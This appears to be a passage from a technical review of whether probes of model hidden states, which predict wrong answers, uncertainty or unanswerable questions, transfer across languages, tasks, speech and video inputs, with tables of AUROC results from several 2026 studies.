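Translation is an easier test because it changes only the language of the question. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a probe on French questions and applied it to five other languages without retraining. They tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B on translated questions from MKQA, which contains real search queries, and Global-MMLU, which contains exam questions. They removed the answer options from the exam questions.

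Their probe applies one linear classifier to a weighted average of the hidden states from all layers, and it learns the weights during training. These are the probe's AUROCs for Qwen3 8B when it reads the last token of the answer. The shortfall is how far the French probe's AUROC falls below that of a probe trained in the test language.

| Test language | MKQA | Shortfall | Global-MMLU | Shortfall |
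|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | – | 0.78 | – |
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| English | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Polish | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Russian | 0.80 | none | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.07 |

Most of the signal transferred, even to Russian, which uses a different script. The loss for Japanese was large on MKQA but much smaller on the exam questions. Kyriakou and colleagues report that transfer broadly weakens with linguistic distance. Removing the middle layers from the probe's average hurt performance most, while removing later layers sometimes helped, probably because those layers contain features specific to French.

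Question difficulty could explain some of this transfer, since the questions are translations of one another, but probably not all of it. Probing the last token of the answer gave an AUROC of 0.82 on Spanish MKQA, compared with 0.71 for the last token of the prompt, so the probe gained a good deal from the answer.

The probabilities transferred less reliably than the ranking. On Russian exam questions, the probe's predicted probability of a correct answer differed from the actual rate by 42 percentage points on average, compared with 16 on French ones. Kyriakou and colleagues link such errors to differences in how often the model answers correctly in each language. But Qwen3 8B answered 27% of the French questions correctly and 22% of the Russian ones, a difference that seems too small to explain the Russian error. An offset between the hidden states for the two languages, like the one described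 earlier for images and text, could produce that error.

Language is a useful comparison with modality because a question can change in either one and keep the same meaning. Transfer should be easier across languages, though, because a multilingual model learns them all through one vocabulary during the same training, whereas images and sound usually pass through encoders and a projector. Success across languages therefore shows that a correctness signal can still work when the form of a question changes, but it doesn't show that the signal would work on inputs that pass through a projector.

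### What helps a probe transfer

The language study kept the task constant, while most of the failures came from studies that changed it. Srey and colleagues' comparison of uncertainty probes helps identify which changes matter. They trained probes on 19 features of a model's internal processing, using seven datasets in three answer formats: short answer, yes-or-no and multiple choice. These are the average AUROCs for three of the features in Qwen3-8B.

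| Feature | New dataset, same answer format | New answer format |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token at the last layer | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Attention to the prompt relative to generated text | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Internal Variance | 0.76 | 0.75 |

A probe on raw hidden states transferred well to new datasets when the answer format stayed the same, but it lost most of its advantage over chance when the format changed. The hidden state at the end of an answer also reflects the type of answer, so a probe can learn features that predict errors only in, say, multiple-choice questions. However, the subject and reasoning changed along with the format, so these results don't show how much of the drop was due to format.

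Internal Variance lost almost no performance. It measures how much the hidden states at different layers disagree in direction, how widely they spread, and how uncertain the model is about its next token. None of these three numbers depends on a particular direction in the hidden space. A model could therefore have a form of uncertainty shared across many tasks without a shared direction, and linear probes of hidden states alone would miss it. The result is tentative because the ranking of features changed considerably in Gemma 3 12B. When Srey and colleagues used the measures of disagreement or spread alone, probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders.

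Simple methods usually transferred best. Probes with extra layers generally did worse than linear ones on new datasets, presumably because they fitted peculiarities of the training data. A few hundred labelled answers were often enough, and label quality mattered more than quantity. On a set of science questions, a score based on word overlap agreed with a human grader on only 55% of answers, while a language-model grader agreed on 94%. Poor labels can make a signal look weaker or more specific to one dataset than it is.

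### Several signals, or one signal mixed with task features?

Probes may fail to transfer between tasks for either of two reasons. The model may have separate signals, such as one for failing to recall a fact and another for making a mistake in arithmetic. Or it may have one signal that every probe picks up along with features of the probe's training task, such as the topic or answer format. In the second case, each probe's direction is the sum of a common part and a task-specific part, and the task-specific part makes the probe less accurate when the task changes.

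*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that general and specific directions coexist. The experiments mainly used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and concerned truth, not the correctness of ordinary answers. Probes transferred well among five types of truth, including definitions, empirical facts and events in fiction, but mostly failed (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. Yet a single probe trained on all the types together performed well on all of them.

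That last result is weaker evidence for a general direction than it seems. Suppose seven tasks have seven perpendicular directions, each separating the two classes' centers by 4 standard deviations. The sum of the seven directions would still separate the centers by about 1.5 standard deviations (4/√7) on every task, for an AUROC of about 0.86. One probe would therefore work on all seven tasks even though they shared no direction. In practice, Azizian and colleagues found that one probe trained on all seven datasets worked about as well as one made by adding the weights of seven separate probes.

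Ying and colleagues also question the use of ordinary cosines. In their data, fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions effectively account for the variation, so differences along the rest lower the cosine without affecting the scores much. They replaced it with the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights dimensions by how the test data vary:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer between probes, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. It is equivalent to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so it comes close to measuring transfer itself. A low ordinary cosine is therefore poor evidence of separate signals, but this measure doesn't explain why some probes agree and others don't.

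Their erasure experiment is more informative. They removed the directions that predicted one type of truth from the hidden states, then trained new probes on the other types. The new probes were still perfect on their own types, which would be surprising if every type depended entirely on one signal. But the probes may have relied on surface cues instead of a separate representation of truth, because a language model wrote most of the statements.

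Steering gave a similar result in a smaller Llama model. Most task-specific directions increased the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones on factual questions, by an average of 0.05 in log-probability. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. A direction that combines unrelated signals would be useful for detection but might be bad for steering. The effects were small, though, and the general direction came partly from sycophantic lies, which have little to do with factual recall.

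Training probes on more and more tasks and testing them on unseen ones would better distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the directions for any two tasks have a cosine of 0.1 because they share a common part, and the centers are again 4 standard deviations apart. A direction from one task would have an AUROC of 0.61 on a new task. Averaging six directions would raise this to 0.71, and averaging forty would raise it to 0.79, because the task-specific parts would increasingly cancel out. If the signals were completely separate, the AUROC would stay at 0.5 however many directions were averaged.

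The results so far favor a shared uncertainty component that is hard to find with few training tasks. Six tasks were not enough for Azizian and colleagues. Liu and others (2024), cited by Ying and colleagues, found that probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well, while those trained on one lost about 25% of their accuracy. A stricter test would keep the questions the same and vary the answer format, just as Kyriakou and colleagues kept the questions the same and varied the language. If a probe for short answers failed on the same questions in multiple-choice form, differences in subject matter could not explain the failure.

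The text results fit uncertainty signals that partly overlap, with more in common when the tasks and answer formats are similar. Completely separate signals would make it hard to explain why probes transfer across languages and among factual datasets, and the failures between facts and mathematics are equally hard to explain if a single signal dominates every probe. A cross-modal experiment that trains its probe on only one text dataset is therefore likely to underestimate what the modalities share. Training on many text tasks would make the probe more likely to find the shared signal.

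## Can a probe trained on typed questions read spoken ones?

The most direct evidence on whether an uncertainty signal persists when the input channel changes comes from He and colleagues. They wanted to predict a voice assistant's mistakes early enough to pass hard questions to a stronger model.

### The same 600 questions, typed and spoken

The main model that He and colleagues tested was MiniCPM-o 4.5, which Cui and colleagues designed to keep listening while it speaks (full-duplex conversation). For each layer, He and colleagues trained a logistic probe on the model's hidden states for 600 typed questions to predict whether its answer would be wrong. They then applied the probes, unchanged, to the hidden states from synthetic spoken versions of the same questions. They ran the same test on three other models.

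| Model | Layers | AUROC on spoken versions |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0 to 8 | 0.54–0.60 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 19 and later | 0.81–0.87 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | rises with depth | up to 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | rises with depth | up to 0.83 |
| Freeze-Omni | all | at most 0.60 |

In three of the four models, a probe trained only on typed questions ranks spoken ones well if it reads a deep enough layer. The exception is Freeze-Omni, whose developers added speech without changing the weights of its language model.

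Two features of the test inflate these scores. The spoken questions were the same 600 as the typed ones, and a probe with 4,096 weights can nearly memorize 600 examples. If a spoken question produces roughly the same hidden state as its typed version, the probe may recall the label. The questions also came from several sources that differ in difficulty, so a probe could raise its score by recognizing the source. On He and colleagues' separate test set of 240 spoken questions, MiniCPM-o 4.5 answered 65% of the mathematics questions correctly, 13% of the knowledge questions, and none of the 20 trick questions. A probe that recognized only the category of each question would reach an AUROC of about 0.76 on that set.

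A second experiment avoids most of this. He and colleagues applied the text-trained probe to 200 recordings from one collection, SD-QA, in which people ask questions that had not appeared in training. The AUROC was 0.760 at layer 22 and 0.800 at layer 25. Each figure has a sampling error of about 0.03, so the difference between the layers means little, but both are far above chance. At layer 22, the probe had scored 0.855 on synthetic speech. The drop could come from the human voices, the new questions, or the loss of the two advantages just described.

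### A final layer that fails only on typed questions

He and colleagues also checked whether a probe works on a subject it was not trained on. They trained on every set of typed questions except mathematics, then tested on mathematics. The AUROC was 0.931 at layer 22 of MiniCPM-o 4.5, but 0.366 at the final layer, which is worse than guessing. When they trained and tested on spoken questions instead, the AUROC at the final layer was 0.936.

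MiniCPM-o's training must have caused the decline, because Qwen3-8B, the language model it was built on, scores 0.958 at its final layer. He and colleagues conjecture that full-duplex training made turn-taking dominate the late layers when the input is text. The model predicts a "listen" or "speak" token before producing any content, and the late layers may have specialized in that choice.

To test this, they moved the weights of the last eight layers halfway back to their values in Qwen3-8B. The probe's AUROC at the second-to-last layer rose from 0.347 to 0.634, but the model ended its turn in none of 100 conversations, down from 99. This links the damaged signal to turn-taking, but only loosely. A milder change to only part of each layer improved the signal somewhat at one layer, and the model still ended every turn. At the final layer, even the halfway change raised the AUROC only to 0.435.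 The conjecture also doesn't explain why spoken input doesn't show the decline, even though turn-taking matters most in spoken conversation. He and colleagues leave that question open.

Probes on the late layers fail here when tested on a new subject, even though the training and test questions are both typed. In the 600-question experiment, where the subjects stayed the same, probes trained on typed questions still worked on spoken ones at those layers.

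### Why the signal is shared from the middle layers on

Typed and spoken questions start out as very different vectors, and several studies have traced where they become alike. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (*Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, 2026) examined two of the models in which the probe transferred, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o 2.6. They used centered kernel alignment, which measures whether positions with similar hidden states in the typed version also have similar hidden states in the spoken one. The early layers of the spoken version aligned little with any layer of the typed version, while a broad band of middle layers aligned strongly.

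Alignment of this kind doesn't guarantee that a probe will transfer. The measure stays the same if all the vectors for one modality rotate together, but after such a rotation the probe's direction might no longer predict failure in that modality. Successful transfer is a more specific finding than alignment because it shows that at least one direction related to failure points roughly the same way for both inputs.

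*Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* suggests how the alignment could arise. In Ultravox, a speech model built on Llama 3.1 8B, 63.6% of the variance in the projected speech vectors lies along directions in which text varies little. By the final layer, that share is below 1%, because the layers amplify the text-like variation about 150 times and leave the rest largely unchanged. If the same happens in MiniCPM-o, the speech input to a text-trained probe varies mostly in ways that text does not at an early layer, and is closer to text at a later one.

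A training experiment also points to the middle layers. *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?* (2026) trained a speech model to make its hidden states resemble those of a text model reading the transcript. Doing this at the middle layer improved performance by 7.4 points, compared with 1.7 at an early layer and 4.4 at a late one. But *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) found that Phi-4-Multimodal's average hidden states for typed and spoken queries become less similar with depth. That study measured cosine similarity, which a constant offset between modalities can lower, so its result doesn't rule out probe transfer.

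Answers also start to form in the middle layers. Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, trained probes to read which of four options a model was about to choose. In MiniCPM-o 4.5, probe accuracy passed the halfway point between chance and its final value at layer 17 for one kind of task and layer 20 for another. Transfer from typed to spoken questions becomes strong at about the same depth, from layer 19. The transferred probe may work there because spoken questions have become text-like, or because the model has begun to settle on an answer and the probe can detect whether it is succeeding. Cho and Park used audio and images instead of typed questions, so the match in depth is only suggestive. If a probe at layer 8 predicted failure on new typed questions but not on spoken ones, that would favor the first explanation,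 since the signal would already exist for text.

### Does the model turn speech into text?

If a speech model internally produces something like a transcript, the layers after that point handle a spoken question much as they would a typed one. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) tested this idea by comparing speech models with cascades, in which a separate speech recognizer writes a transcript and a language model answers from it. Billa paired each open-weight speech model with a cascade that used the same language model, so that differences in reasoning ability would not affect the comparison.

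Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its cascade. When the two systems sorted news stories into four topics, their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.93. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. In one question, both even misheard "a mountie" as "Amante", lost the clue that pointed to Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade, with a kappa of 0.54 on judging whether a film review was positive.

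Billa then examined the two models with a logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to earlier hidden states to see which words they would produce. Words from the transcript began to appear at about layer 20 of 32. At Ultravox's last layer, they made up 34% of the decoded tokens. Billa gave this rough text to a separate copy of Llama, which chose nearly the same news topics as Ultravox (kappa 0.94) but often disagreed with it about sentiment (0.14) and commonsense questions (0.25). A few keywords are enough to identify a news topic, but losing the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a review. Ultravox must therefore use information that is missing from the decoded words.

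An erasure experiment suggests that the models need their internal text, but the erasure stayed active while they wrote their replies and may have damaged their ability to write as well as their understanding of the speech. Removing the directions that predict the transcript's first word, at nine layers at once, cut accuracy to nearly zero on every task in both models. Removing the same number of random directions lowered Ultravox's accuracy on news topics by only 4 points. Guessing would score about 50% on the two-way sentiment task, so a score near zero means that the models had stopped giving usable answers.

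Text can emerge even in models that were not trained in speech recognition. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) studied models trained on sentences that switch between speech and text partway through. In one based on Llama 3.2 3B, the written form of about 62% of spoken words appeared among the logit lens's ten most likely tokens in at least one layer. The models sometimes went beyond transcription. After the spoken words "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the text token "London" appeared in the middle layers, even though the model was going to reply in speech tokens. There were also errors, such as "line" for "lime".

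Recovery depended heavily on the training recipe. In Sternberg and colleagues' own versions of the model, it was 49% with text pretraining and sentences that mixed speech and text. It fell to 4% when speech and text appeared only in separate sequences, and to 2% with mixed sentences but no text pretraining. Across about 14 model variants, those with more recoverable words also tended to answer more spoken factual questions correctly, but nobody intervened on the internal text to test whether it caused the difference.

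These results suggest that the probe may have failed on Freeze-Omni because a language model needs training that ties spoken words to written ones before the two share a failure direction. Freezing may not be the decisive factor, though. The version trained on separate sequences had new weights and still showed little internal text, and *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* argues that the training objective matters more than which components it changes. Freeze-Omni is also only one model, and it differs from the others in many ways. Training and testing a probe on Freeze-Omni's spoken questions would show whether the model lacks a readable failure signal for speech or has one along a different direction.

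### A shared signal, or a shared question?

If the model has turned speech into text-like content by layer 19, a probe trained on typed questions receives nearly the same input when the question is spoken. The probe could then succeed by detecting which questions are difficult, without detecting how well the model is handling a question in a particular run.

Questions that a model gets right in only one channel could distinguish these possibilities, and they are fairly common. Hsu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Omni 1,000 reasoning questions in typed and spoken form. It answered 233 correctly only when they were typed and 107 correctly only when they were spoken. If the model answered about 60% of the spoken questions correctly, even a complete list of its typed errors would predict its spoken errors with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The channels differ less on knowledge questions, as the same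 model's accuracy on a broad exam benchmark was only 3 points lower when the questions were spoken. Good transfer on factual questions is therefore weak evidence of transfer on tasks where speech itself causes the errors.

He et al. have some evidence that hidden states contain more than the wording of the question. Their probe for live use, trained on spoken questions, predicted errors on four outside question sets with an average AUROC of 0.783. A classifier trained on the words of the same questions scored 0.532, and GPT-5.4 mini, prompted to judge from a transcript whether a small voice assistant would get the question wrong, scored 0.722. On the questions used to develop the probe, its lead over GPT-5.4 mini was largest for those in Chinese and those about little-known people and things. Whether the assistant gets the latter right depends on which facts it has learned.

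The live probe was also good at flagging cases where the model had misheard (0.889), but no better than chance at flagging slips in multi-step reasoning (0.469). Mishearing depends partly on the recording, so the probe appears to respond to more than the question. But rare names are both hard to hear and hard to know about, and He and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the influence of the question from that of the model's state in a particular session. Typed questions contain no mishearing, so a text-trained probe has no examples of it to learn from. It might still detect the consequences, since a question about "Amante at a subway" makes little sense whether typed or spoken.

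A probe on the middle layers could also miss effects that arise later. In the last six of Qwen2.5-Omni's 28 layers, Hsu and colleagues measured the margin between the probability of the correct answer and that of the most probable wrong answer. The typed version's margin was larger by 0.14 on average among questions the model got right only when typed, and the spoken version's was larger by 0.23 among those it got right only when spoken. Some difference in this direction was inevitable because the researchers sorted the questions by outcome, but it shows that typed and spoken versions can differ again after the layers where they look most alike.

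Attention is one possible cause. In these late layers, Qwen2.5-Omni typically spread most of its attention over 3.7 times as many tokens for a spoken question as for a typed one. When Hsu and colleagues made the model concentrate its attention on fewer speech tokens, the gap between its two candidate answers widened, whichever one was correct. Presenting the same question as speech rather than text can therefore change how strongly a model prefers an answer, which is closer to a change in confidence than a change in question difficulty.

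Cho and Park show that a model's hidden states can contain information about a likely disagreement between its answers without that information steering the answers. They gave three omni-modal models the same multiple-choice questions with either audio or an image as evidence. MiniCPM-o 4.5 chose different answers for the two versions in 36% of cases on one family of tasks and 70% on a family of spatial tasks. A probe given the hidden states from both versions predicted these disagreements with a balanced accuracy of 0.64 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. A constant offset between audio and images did not explain the probe's success.

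The useful information lay almost entirely outside the three dimensions that encoded the model's answer. Strong pushes along the answer dimensions changed 83% to 100% of predictions, while equally strong pushes along the two main disagreement dimensions changed at most 5%, about as many as random pushes. Cho and Park note that the disagreement dimensions may partly reflect difficulty or ambiguity. Measuring disagreement also requires both hidden states, so a model that receives only the audio lacks this signal. Still, the text-to-speech probe may also read a direction that doesn't affect the model's behavior.

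### When the recording does not contain the answer

In the studies so far, most errors came from missing knowledge or faulty reasoning. A recording can also lack the information a question asks for. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues, 2026) combined typed questions with recordings of people reading encyclopedia passages aloud. Of the 376 questions, 235 were written to look answerable but had no answer in the recording. Qwen2-Audio answered 94% of these. It still answered 70% when the prompt told it to say so if the information was missing.

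Nesterenko and colleagues then tested whether hidden states could predict, before the first word of a reply, which unanswerable questions the model would answer anyway. They sampled ten replies to each question and trained a linear probe to predict how many would contain an invented answer. They trained and tested the probe only on unanswerable questions, so it could not succeed by telling them apart from answerable ones. The probe therefore predicts how the model will respond when the evidence is missing, but does not test for an answerability signal.

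| Hidden states used | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last position of the prompt | 0.580 | 0.773 | 0.733 | 0.771 |
| Average over text positions | 0.709 | 0.698 | 0.695 | 0.747 |
| Average over all positions | 0.466 | 0.555 | 0.698 | 0.707 |
| Average over audio positions | 0.319 | 0.568 | 0.539 | 0.484 |

Probes work at the last prompt position from the middle layer on, but fail at the audio positions in every layer. This makes sense if the recording comes before the question in the prompt, because the hidden states at the audio positions would then be identical for every question about the same recording. The model's risk of inventing an answer depends on the recording and the question together, so the model can only represent that risk once it has received both.

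The scores are imprecise because only 25 of the 235 questions belonged to the smaller class, those the model tended not to answer. The best of the sixteen scores has a 95% interval from 0.671 to 0.863. Several neighboring scores are similar, so pure luck is an unlikely explanation for it. The semantic entropy of the ten sampled replies did no better than chance (0.506), because the model nearly always made the same choice, to answer or to decline, all ten times.

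The way Nesterenko and colleagues split the data affected the AUROC more than any choice of layer. Each passage had about five unanswerable questions, so a random split would put some questions about a recording in the training set and others in the test set. The AUROC was close to 1 with a random split, but fell to about chance when they kept all questions about a passage together. They do not specify which probe this comparison used, but it can't have been one of the best in the table, whose scores come from the stricter split. That probe had probably learned to identify recordings and associate each with the model's behavior on it. Typed and spoken versions of the same question could cause a similar leak in He and colleagues' 600-question test, so their results on recordings of new questions are stronger evidence.

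The study also suggests that results from synthetic speech may carry over to human speech, at least for Qwen2-Audio. Nesterenko and colleagues had both a synthetic and a human reading of 26 passages and asked the same questions about both. With the prompt that allowed it to decline, Qwen2-Audio invented answers to 79% of unanswerable questions about synthetic recordings and 72% about human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A cascade's rate rose from 11% on synthetic recordings to 66% on human ones, as its recognizer made more mistakes on human voices. This contrast fits Billa's finding that Qwen2-Audio is the less cascade-like of the two models, although this cascade used a different language model.

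Nesterenko and colleagues trained and tested their probe only on recordings, so their study does not show whether missing evidence produces the same signal in speech and text. Because the written passages exist, this could easily be tested by training the probe on questions about typed passages and then testing it on recordings of different passages. Qwen2-Audio would be a hard test, because Hsu and colleagues found no clear band of middle layers in which its typed and spoken inputs align. If a probe did transfer in that model, something other than a shared text-like representation of the passage would have to explain it.

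## Is missing visual evidence represented like a faulty question?

The speech experiments changed the input channel and kept the question the same. In TRAPSBench, the video benchmark by Pramono and colleagues, every input is a video with a typed question, and the fault lies in either the video or the question. The benchmark tests whether insufficient evidence has a common internal form in both cases.

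### Four ways to make a question unanswerable

Pramono and colleagues generated the videos with a physics simulator, which also provides the true outcome of each scene. Each of the 1,404 pairs contains an answerable case and an unanswerable one that differ in a single respect.

| Fault | Pairs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked view | 202 | An opaque wall hides the outcome. |
| Unobservable detail | 202 | The video stays the same, but the question asks about something it doesn't show. |
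| Chaotic scene | 500 | The video stops before the dice, balls or seesaw settle. |
| False premise | 500 | The video stays the same, but the question refers to something that doesn't exist. |

The first two kinds of fault use ordinary scenes, such as ramps, pendulums and dominoes. The other two use scenes so sensitive to their starting conditions that nobody could predict the outcome from the opening frames.

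### Models decline faulty questions more readily

Sixteen models answered the questions, and a panel of three language models judged whether each reply abstained. These are the percentages of unanswerable cases that five of the sixteen models declined when the prompt did not mention abstaining.

| Model | Blocked view | Unobservable detail | Chaotic scene | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 18.7 | 23.3 | 9.3 | 62.8 |
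| Gemma 4 E4B | 11.0 | 40.7 | 60.0 | 63.5 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 19.9 | 45.6 | 18.1 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 16.6 | 24.5 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 23.7 | 28.6 | 0.4 | 23.8 |

The typical model abstained about four times as often when the question was faulty as when something was missing from the video. Most of that gap comes from the chaotic scenes, where the median ratio is between 7 and 8, compared with about 2 for the ordinary scenes.

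False premises may be easier to catch because they can be detected from the wording alone. When asked for the weight of the color red, the largest Qwen3-VL model replied that colors have no weight, which counted as abstaining. But when given a seesaw video that stopped early, the same model predicted that the ball would land in the right-hand bin. A model may not need any sense of uncertainty to reject a nonsensical question, so the questions about unobservable details are a fairer comparison with gaps in the video.

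All these figures come from the first version of the benchmark. A later review found duplicated clips and questions that didn't match their videos. Pramono and colleagues fixed these and reran the models on everything except the false premises. On the corrected ordinary scenes, the median ratio rises from about 2 to about 3.3, although two Gemini models abstain slightly more often when a wall blocks the view. The gap between faulty questions and missing visual evidence therefore doesn't depend entirely on nonsensical wording.

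Models can often detect missing evidence if the prompt tells them how to respond to it. An instruction to say "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient raised abstention on the unanswerable cases from 3–49% to 34–86%. But with this instruction, Gemma 4 E4B also declined 26% of the answerable cases, up from 3%.

Abstention may also depend more on how damaged an image looks than on how much information is missing. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) added an "unknown" option to visual questions. With no image, none of the four models tested chose "unknown". With heavy noise added to the image, Gemma-12B chose it 78% of the time and Qwen3-32B 81%, while the other two never did. We would not expect an internal signal that detected only visible damage to respond to a faulty question.

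### Does a probe for missing evidence detect faulty questions?

A model that rarely abstains may still encode whether a question is answerable, so Pramono and colleagues looked for this signal in the hidden states of three open-weight models. For each kind of fault, they trained a logistic probe at every layer to separate unanswerable cases from answerable ones, then tested it on a different kind. A probe that had only learned to spot walls would fail this test. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer.

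| Trained on → tested on | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | LLaVA-Video-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Same scenes, different source of the deficit* | | | |
| Chaotic scene → false premise | 0.871 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| False premise → chaotic scene | 0.813 | 0.998 | 0.970 |
| Blocked view → unobservable detail | 0.882 | 0.877 | 0.863 |
| Unobservable detail → blocked view | 0.838 | 0.657 | 0.820 |
| *Different scenes, same source* | | | |
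| Blocked view → chaotic scene | 0.757 | 0.868 | 0.695 |
| Chaotic scene → blocked view | 0.882 | 0.715 | 0.640 |
| Unobservable detail → false premise | 0.693 | 0.964 | 0.868 |
| False premise → unobservable detail | 0.573 | 0.896 | 0.830 |
| *Different scenes, different source* | | | |
| Blocked view → false premise | 0.913 | 0.909 | 0.962 |
| False premise → blocked view | 0.860 | 0.674 | 0.801 |
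| Unobservable detail → chaotic scene | 0.645 | 0.863 | 0.603 |
| Chaotic scene → unobservable detail | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.522 |

In Qwen3-VL-8B, probes transferred between gaps in the video and faults in the question with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.88 when the scenes stayed the same. The highest score, 0.913, came from a transfer that changed both the scenes and the source of the deficit. Scores ranged from 0.657 to 0.998 in Gemma 4 E4B and from 0.522 to 1.000 in LLaVA-Video-7B.

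If a model used one signal for faulty questions and another for faulty videos, probes should transfer best within each group. But Qwen3-VL-8B's lowest score, 0.573, was for transfer between the two kinds of faulty question, and the reverse transfer reached only 0.693. On average, changing the scenes lowered scores more than changing the source of the deficit in all three models, though the difference was small in Gemma 4 E4B (0.861 against 0.881).

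Part of that pattern may be an artifact. Faulty questions reuse the videos from the answerable cases, and for each type of scene, the two datasets appear to have identical answerable halves. A probe trained on blocked views would then have seen half of the test cases for unobservable details in training, correctly labelled as answerable. With thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples, the probe could nearly memorize them, which would raise its AUROC.

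The last four rows of the table avoid this problem because their training and test sets share no videos or questions. Their averages are 0.795 for Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.833 for Gemma 4 E4B and 0.722 for LLaVA-Video-7B. These are probably the best estimates of how well an answerability signal transfers from pictures to questions, though they may be too low because the scenes also differ between training and test.

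Choosing the best layer using test-set labels, however, inflates the scores. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the best layers range from layer 2 to layer 36. A single answerability signal should be readable in a consistent band of layers, as the failure signal for spoken questions was from layer 19 on. Such scatter is more typical of picking the highest of many noisy scores.

Results at a fixed layer are weaker for chaotic scenes. At layer 32 of Qwen3-VL-8B, a simpler classifier assigned each case to the class whose average hidden state was closer to its own. It caught 89% of the scenes in which a wall hid the outcome, but only 34% of those with a tunnel exit, 18% of those with balls falling through pins and 7% of those with tumbling dice. The internal signal seems to be stronger when the gap in the video is more obvious.

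A probe could also succeed just by detecting that the model is about to abstain. To check this, Pramono and colleagues trained and tested new probes on only the unanswerable cases that the model had answered anyway and their answerable partners. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the average for each group of transfers fell by no more than 0.03. The drops were larger for Gemma 4 E4B. Its average fell from 0.833 to 0.725 when both the scenes and the source changed, and its transfer from chaotic scenes to unobservable details fell from 0.885 to 0.579. The original probes for Gemma were therefore partly detecting that the model was about to abstain. Even so, the median across all twelve transfers stayed between 0.73 and 0.82 in the three models, so their hidden states contain information about missing evidence that their answers don't reflect.

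Pramono and colleagues conclude that visual and textual faults share an "evidence is insufficient" representation, partly because steering along some of these directions changes how often the models abstain. The probe results support a partial overlap. Probes average above 0.7 on unfamiliar scenes with a different kind of fault, which would not happen if the signals were entirely separate, unless the choice of layer accounts for most of the effect. But probes fail to transfer between two kinds of faulty question, which should not happen if a single signal dominated.

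### Depending on an image without having enough evidence

Studies of single images disagree about whether answerability can be read from a model's internal states. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) trained linear probes to separate answerable from unanswerable visual questions. The best probes, at layers 19 and 20 of a 7-billion-parameter model, scored about 91%. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (Kim, Song and Lim, 2026) found almost no signal of answerability in InstructBLIP, an older vision-language model.

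Kim and colleagues used 10,000 image-question pairs from UNK-VQA, a dataset of ordinary visual questions that have been altered. The changes include replacing a word, negating the question, swapping the image, masking part of it, and copying part of it to another place. Some questions remain answerable after these changes. The researchers selected equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable cases for each type of change, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting the change.

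Every method they tried came close to guessing on the 2,000 test cases:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Similarity of image and question, measured by a separate model | 0.543 |
| Confidence in the generated answer | 0.539 |
| Linear probe on the module that connects the image encoder to the language model | 0.521 |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.515 |
| Linear probe on the representation of the question | 0.511 |
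| Drop in confidence when the relevant part of the image is removed | 0.500 |

The nonlinear probe had reached 0.772 on its training data, so it had mostly memorized examples.

The last row is for a test of whether a model's answer depends more heavily on the relevant part of an image when the image contains what the question needs. To measure this dependence, Kim and colleagues used other models to locate the object in question, painted over it with the image's average color, and recalculated InstructBLIP's confidence in its original answer. Confidence fell by an average of 0.143, compared with 0.026 when they covered a random area of the same size. This shows that the model was using the right part of the image, but the size of the drop did not indicate whether the question was answerable.

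A model's confidence in an answer can depend on visual evidence even when that evidence is insufficient to establish the answer. For example, covering the instrument in a photograph would make a model less confident that the instrument is a violin, even if the photograph was never clear enough to rule out a viola.

However, the method could have missed a weak relationship. Kim and colleagues found a region to mask in only 54.7% of the test cases and recorded a drop of zero for the rest. If masks were equally common in both classes, about 30% of the comparisons (0.547²) involved two masked images, and the others averaged out to chance. An AUROC of 0.58 among the masked cases would then have appeared as about 0.52 overall.

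The two studies may conflict largely because they probed different parts of their models. Kim and colleagues probed the connecting module and the question's representation, whereas *From Knowing to Abstaining* got its best results deep in the model. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast for a related failure, in which a model gives much the same answer with or without the image. Probes on the hidden states of two language models detected such answers, but probes on the vision encoder and the projector did not. Logistic probes on the hidden states were 57% to 75% accurate on matched examples.

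This makes sense if answerability depends on how the image and the question fit together. Until the model has combined them, a probe may have nothing to find. The InstructBLIP result is therefore weak evidence against a signal in the later layers of newer models. It does show that we can't assume signals from the earlier stages, or from the model's confidence, track missing evidence.

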